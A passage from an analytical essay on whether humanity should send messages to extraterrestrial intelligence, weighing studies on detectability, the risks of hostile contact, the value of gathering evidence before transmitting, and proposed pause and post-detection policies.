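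Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, describe what could happen after contact. Humans have had radio for only about a century, so almost any civilisation we met would be older and far more powerful. It might help us solve our problems. It might also attack us for its own benefit, or because it thought an expanding humanity threatened other civilisations. Even friendly visitors could bring a disease. However, if civilisations could keep expanding exponentially, we would probably have noticed one already, so those that expand that way may not last. Baum and colleagues describe more harmful scenarios than helpful ones, but warn that this doesn't make harm more likely. They are right, because the number of scenarios we can think of doesn't determine how likely an outcome is. Thinking of three reasons why an agent might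 want candles lit, for example, doesn't make it three times as likely to want that.

In February 2015, a group that included the science-fiction writer David Brin and Elon Musk issued a statement against sending messages to extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI) without a worldwide discussion. The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?* quotes their view that it is "impossible to predict whether ETI will be benign or hostile". The group also demanded a worldwide consensus, as Associations Now (2015) reported, so that a few people with powerful transmitters couldn't decide for everyone. Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017) says that aliens would be less likely to want our resources than to fear us as a new space-faring civilisation.

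The astronomer Seth Shostak thinks it is too late to worry, because a civilisation advanced enough to threaten us could presumably detect our ordinary radio and television signals already. Those signals are between 100 and a million times too weak for our own instruments to detect from 100 light years away, but our instruments become about 100 times more sensitive every century. Brin thinks the signals are too weak for anyone to detect at such distances.

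Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculated how far away a listener with a one-square-kilometre antenna could detect various transmissions:

| Transmission | Greatest distance, in light years |
|---|---|
| Message from the Lone Signal project | 1.5 |
| Carrier wave of one television station | 50 |
| US military radar, narrow-band signal | 60,000 |
| Arecibo radar, narrow-band signal | 200,000 |

The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so such a listener at that distance would miss the Lone Signal message but could pick up our television. The study concluded that weak messages like Lone Signal's should continue. The arithmetic supports that conclusion even though Lone Signal paid for the study, but it doesn't cover a powerful message beamed at the same star for years.

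A message makes a difference only to listeners who would detect it but would otherwise have missed us. If help and harm would be equally large, then

d = P(message detected by someone who would otherwise miss us) × [P(help) − P(harm)]

The first factor is practically zero for a weak message but may not be for a strong one. If it isn't, the answer depends on whether the term in brackets is positive or negative, which nobody knows.

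Douglas Vakoch, who favours sending messages, argues that other civilisations may stay silent until they hear from us. If so, a message could achieve something that listening can't, but the reply might not be welcome. *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations* argues that the benefits could greatly exceed the drawbacks if the risk is no greater than that of natural catastrophes. It is hard to show that the risk is that low when we have observed no civilisation besides our own. Not all supporters deny the risk. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022) points out that the SETI Institute, an American research organisation, had said only that there was "little point" in worrying about it.

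### What is it worth to find out first?

A natural response is to wait until we know more. Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, objects that waiting would be pointless, because nothing short of detecting extraterrestrials could tell us whether contact would be good or bad. He offers a proof that the question is undecidable, meaning that no computer program could answer it. The proof turns the question into a case of the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be undecidable. But easy questions can be turned into cases of the halting problem too, so this doesn't show that the question is undecidable. He would need to show instead that a method for answering the question would also solve the halting problem.

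The informal claim may still be true, since telescopes can't observe intentions. But evidence can be useful without being conclusive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contact is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100. Sending a message and staying silent then both have an expected value of zero. If we could find out the answer first, we would send the message only if contact would be good, which is worth

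1/2 × 100 = 50

Now suppose our only clue is right 60 per cent of the time. After a favourable clue, sending is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. Clues are favourable half the time, so the clue is worth 10. We need to multiply all these values by the chance that anyone hears the message. If bad contact were worth −1,000 instead, the same clue would be worth nothing, because we should stay silent even when it is favourable. It would have to be right more than 91 per cent of the time to change the decision.

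Baum and colleagues expect further exploration to narrow the possibilities by showing how common Earth-like planets are, how many have signs of life in their atmospheres, and whether any emit artificial signals. Most of this evidence would help show whether anyone is within range, and much less of it would help show what they would want. It could still affect the decision, because a powerful transmitter is hardly worth paying for if nobody lives nearby.

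Waiting is also reversible, unlike sending a radio signal. One exchange with a planet 50 light years away takes a century, so a ten-year pause would lengthen the wait for a first reply by only a tenth. Cooper (2017), in *METI*, asks whether we could use the time for research and for reaching agreement, if nobody is likely to hear the present messages. But if we pause indefinitely, and Vakoch is right that every civilisation waits for another to speak, none will ever hear anything. Silencing our other transmissions as well would do far more harm, because they include the radar that finds dangerous asteroids. Shostak refuses to "hamstring every future generation" in this way.

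This suggests a time-limited pause on only strong, targeted messages, while listening and ordinary radio continue. Haqq-Misra prefers a policy he calls preliminary neutrality, which treats the value of contact as zero and lets people listen and transmit until either succeeds. They would then stop transmitting while the world discussed what to do. But not knowing whether a value is positive or negative doesn't make it zero, and extraterrestrials will have heard any successful message before the discussion begins.

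Baum and colleagues advise sending only simple mathematics in early messages to extraterrestrials, because a hostile civilisation could use facts about human biology to design a weapon. This precaution sacrifices very little. They also suggest cutting greenhouse gas emissions, partly so that civilisations that value ecosystems don't see us as destructive. This reasoning is much weaker because it relies on one imagined motive among many, though they admit that there are better reasons to cut emissions.

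*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) says that no policy currently guides or limits messages to possible extraterrestrials, and that people send them without the consent of most of humanity. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft of new principles for researchers who find a signal. Under the draft, nobody should reply before international consultations have taken place. A footnote excludes messages sent before any detection, so the draft doesn't restrict messaging while we know nothing about who might be listening.

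Nobody can propose a similar research programme for the being that likes candles. No survey would show whether it prefers them lit or unlit, so there is no evidence worth waiting for or seeking. The same is true of the simulation operator who cares about keyboards.
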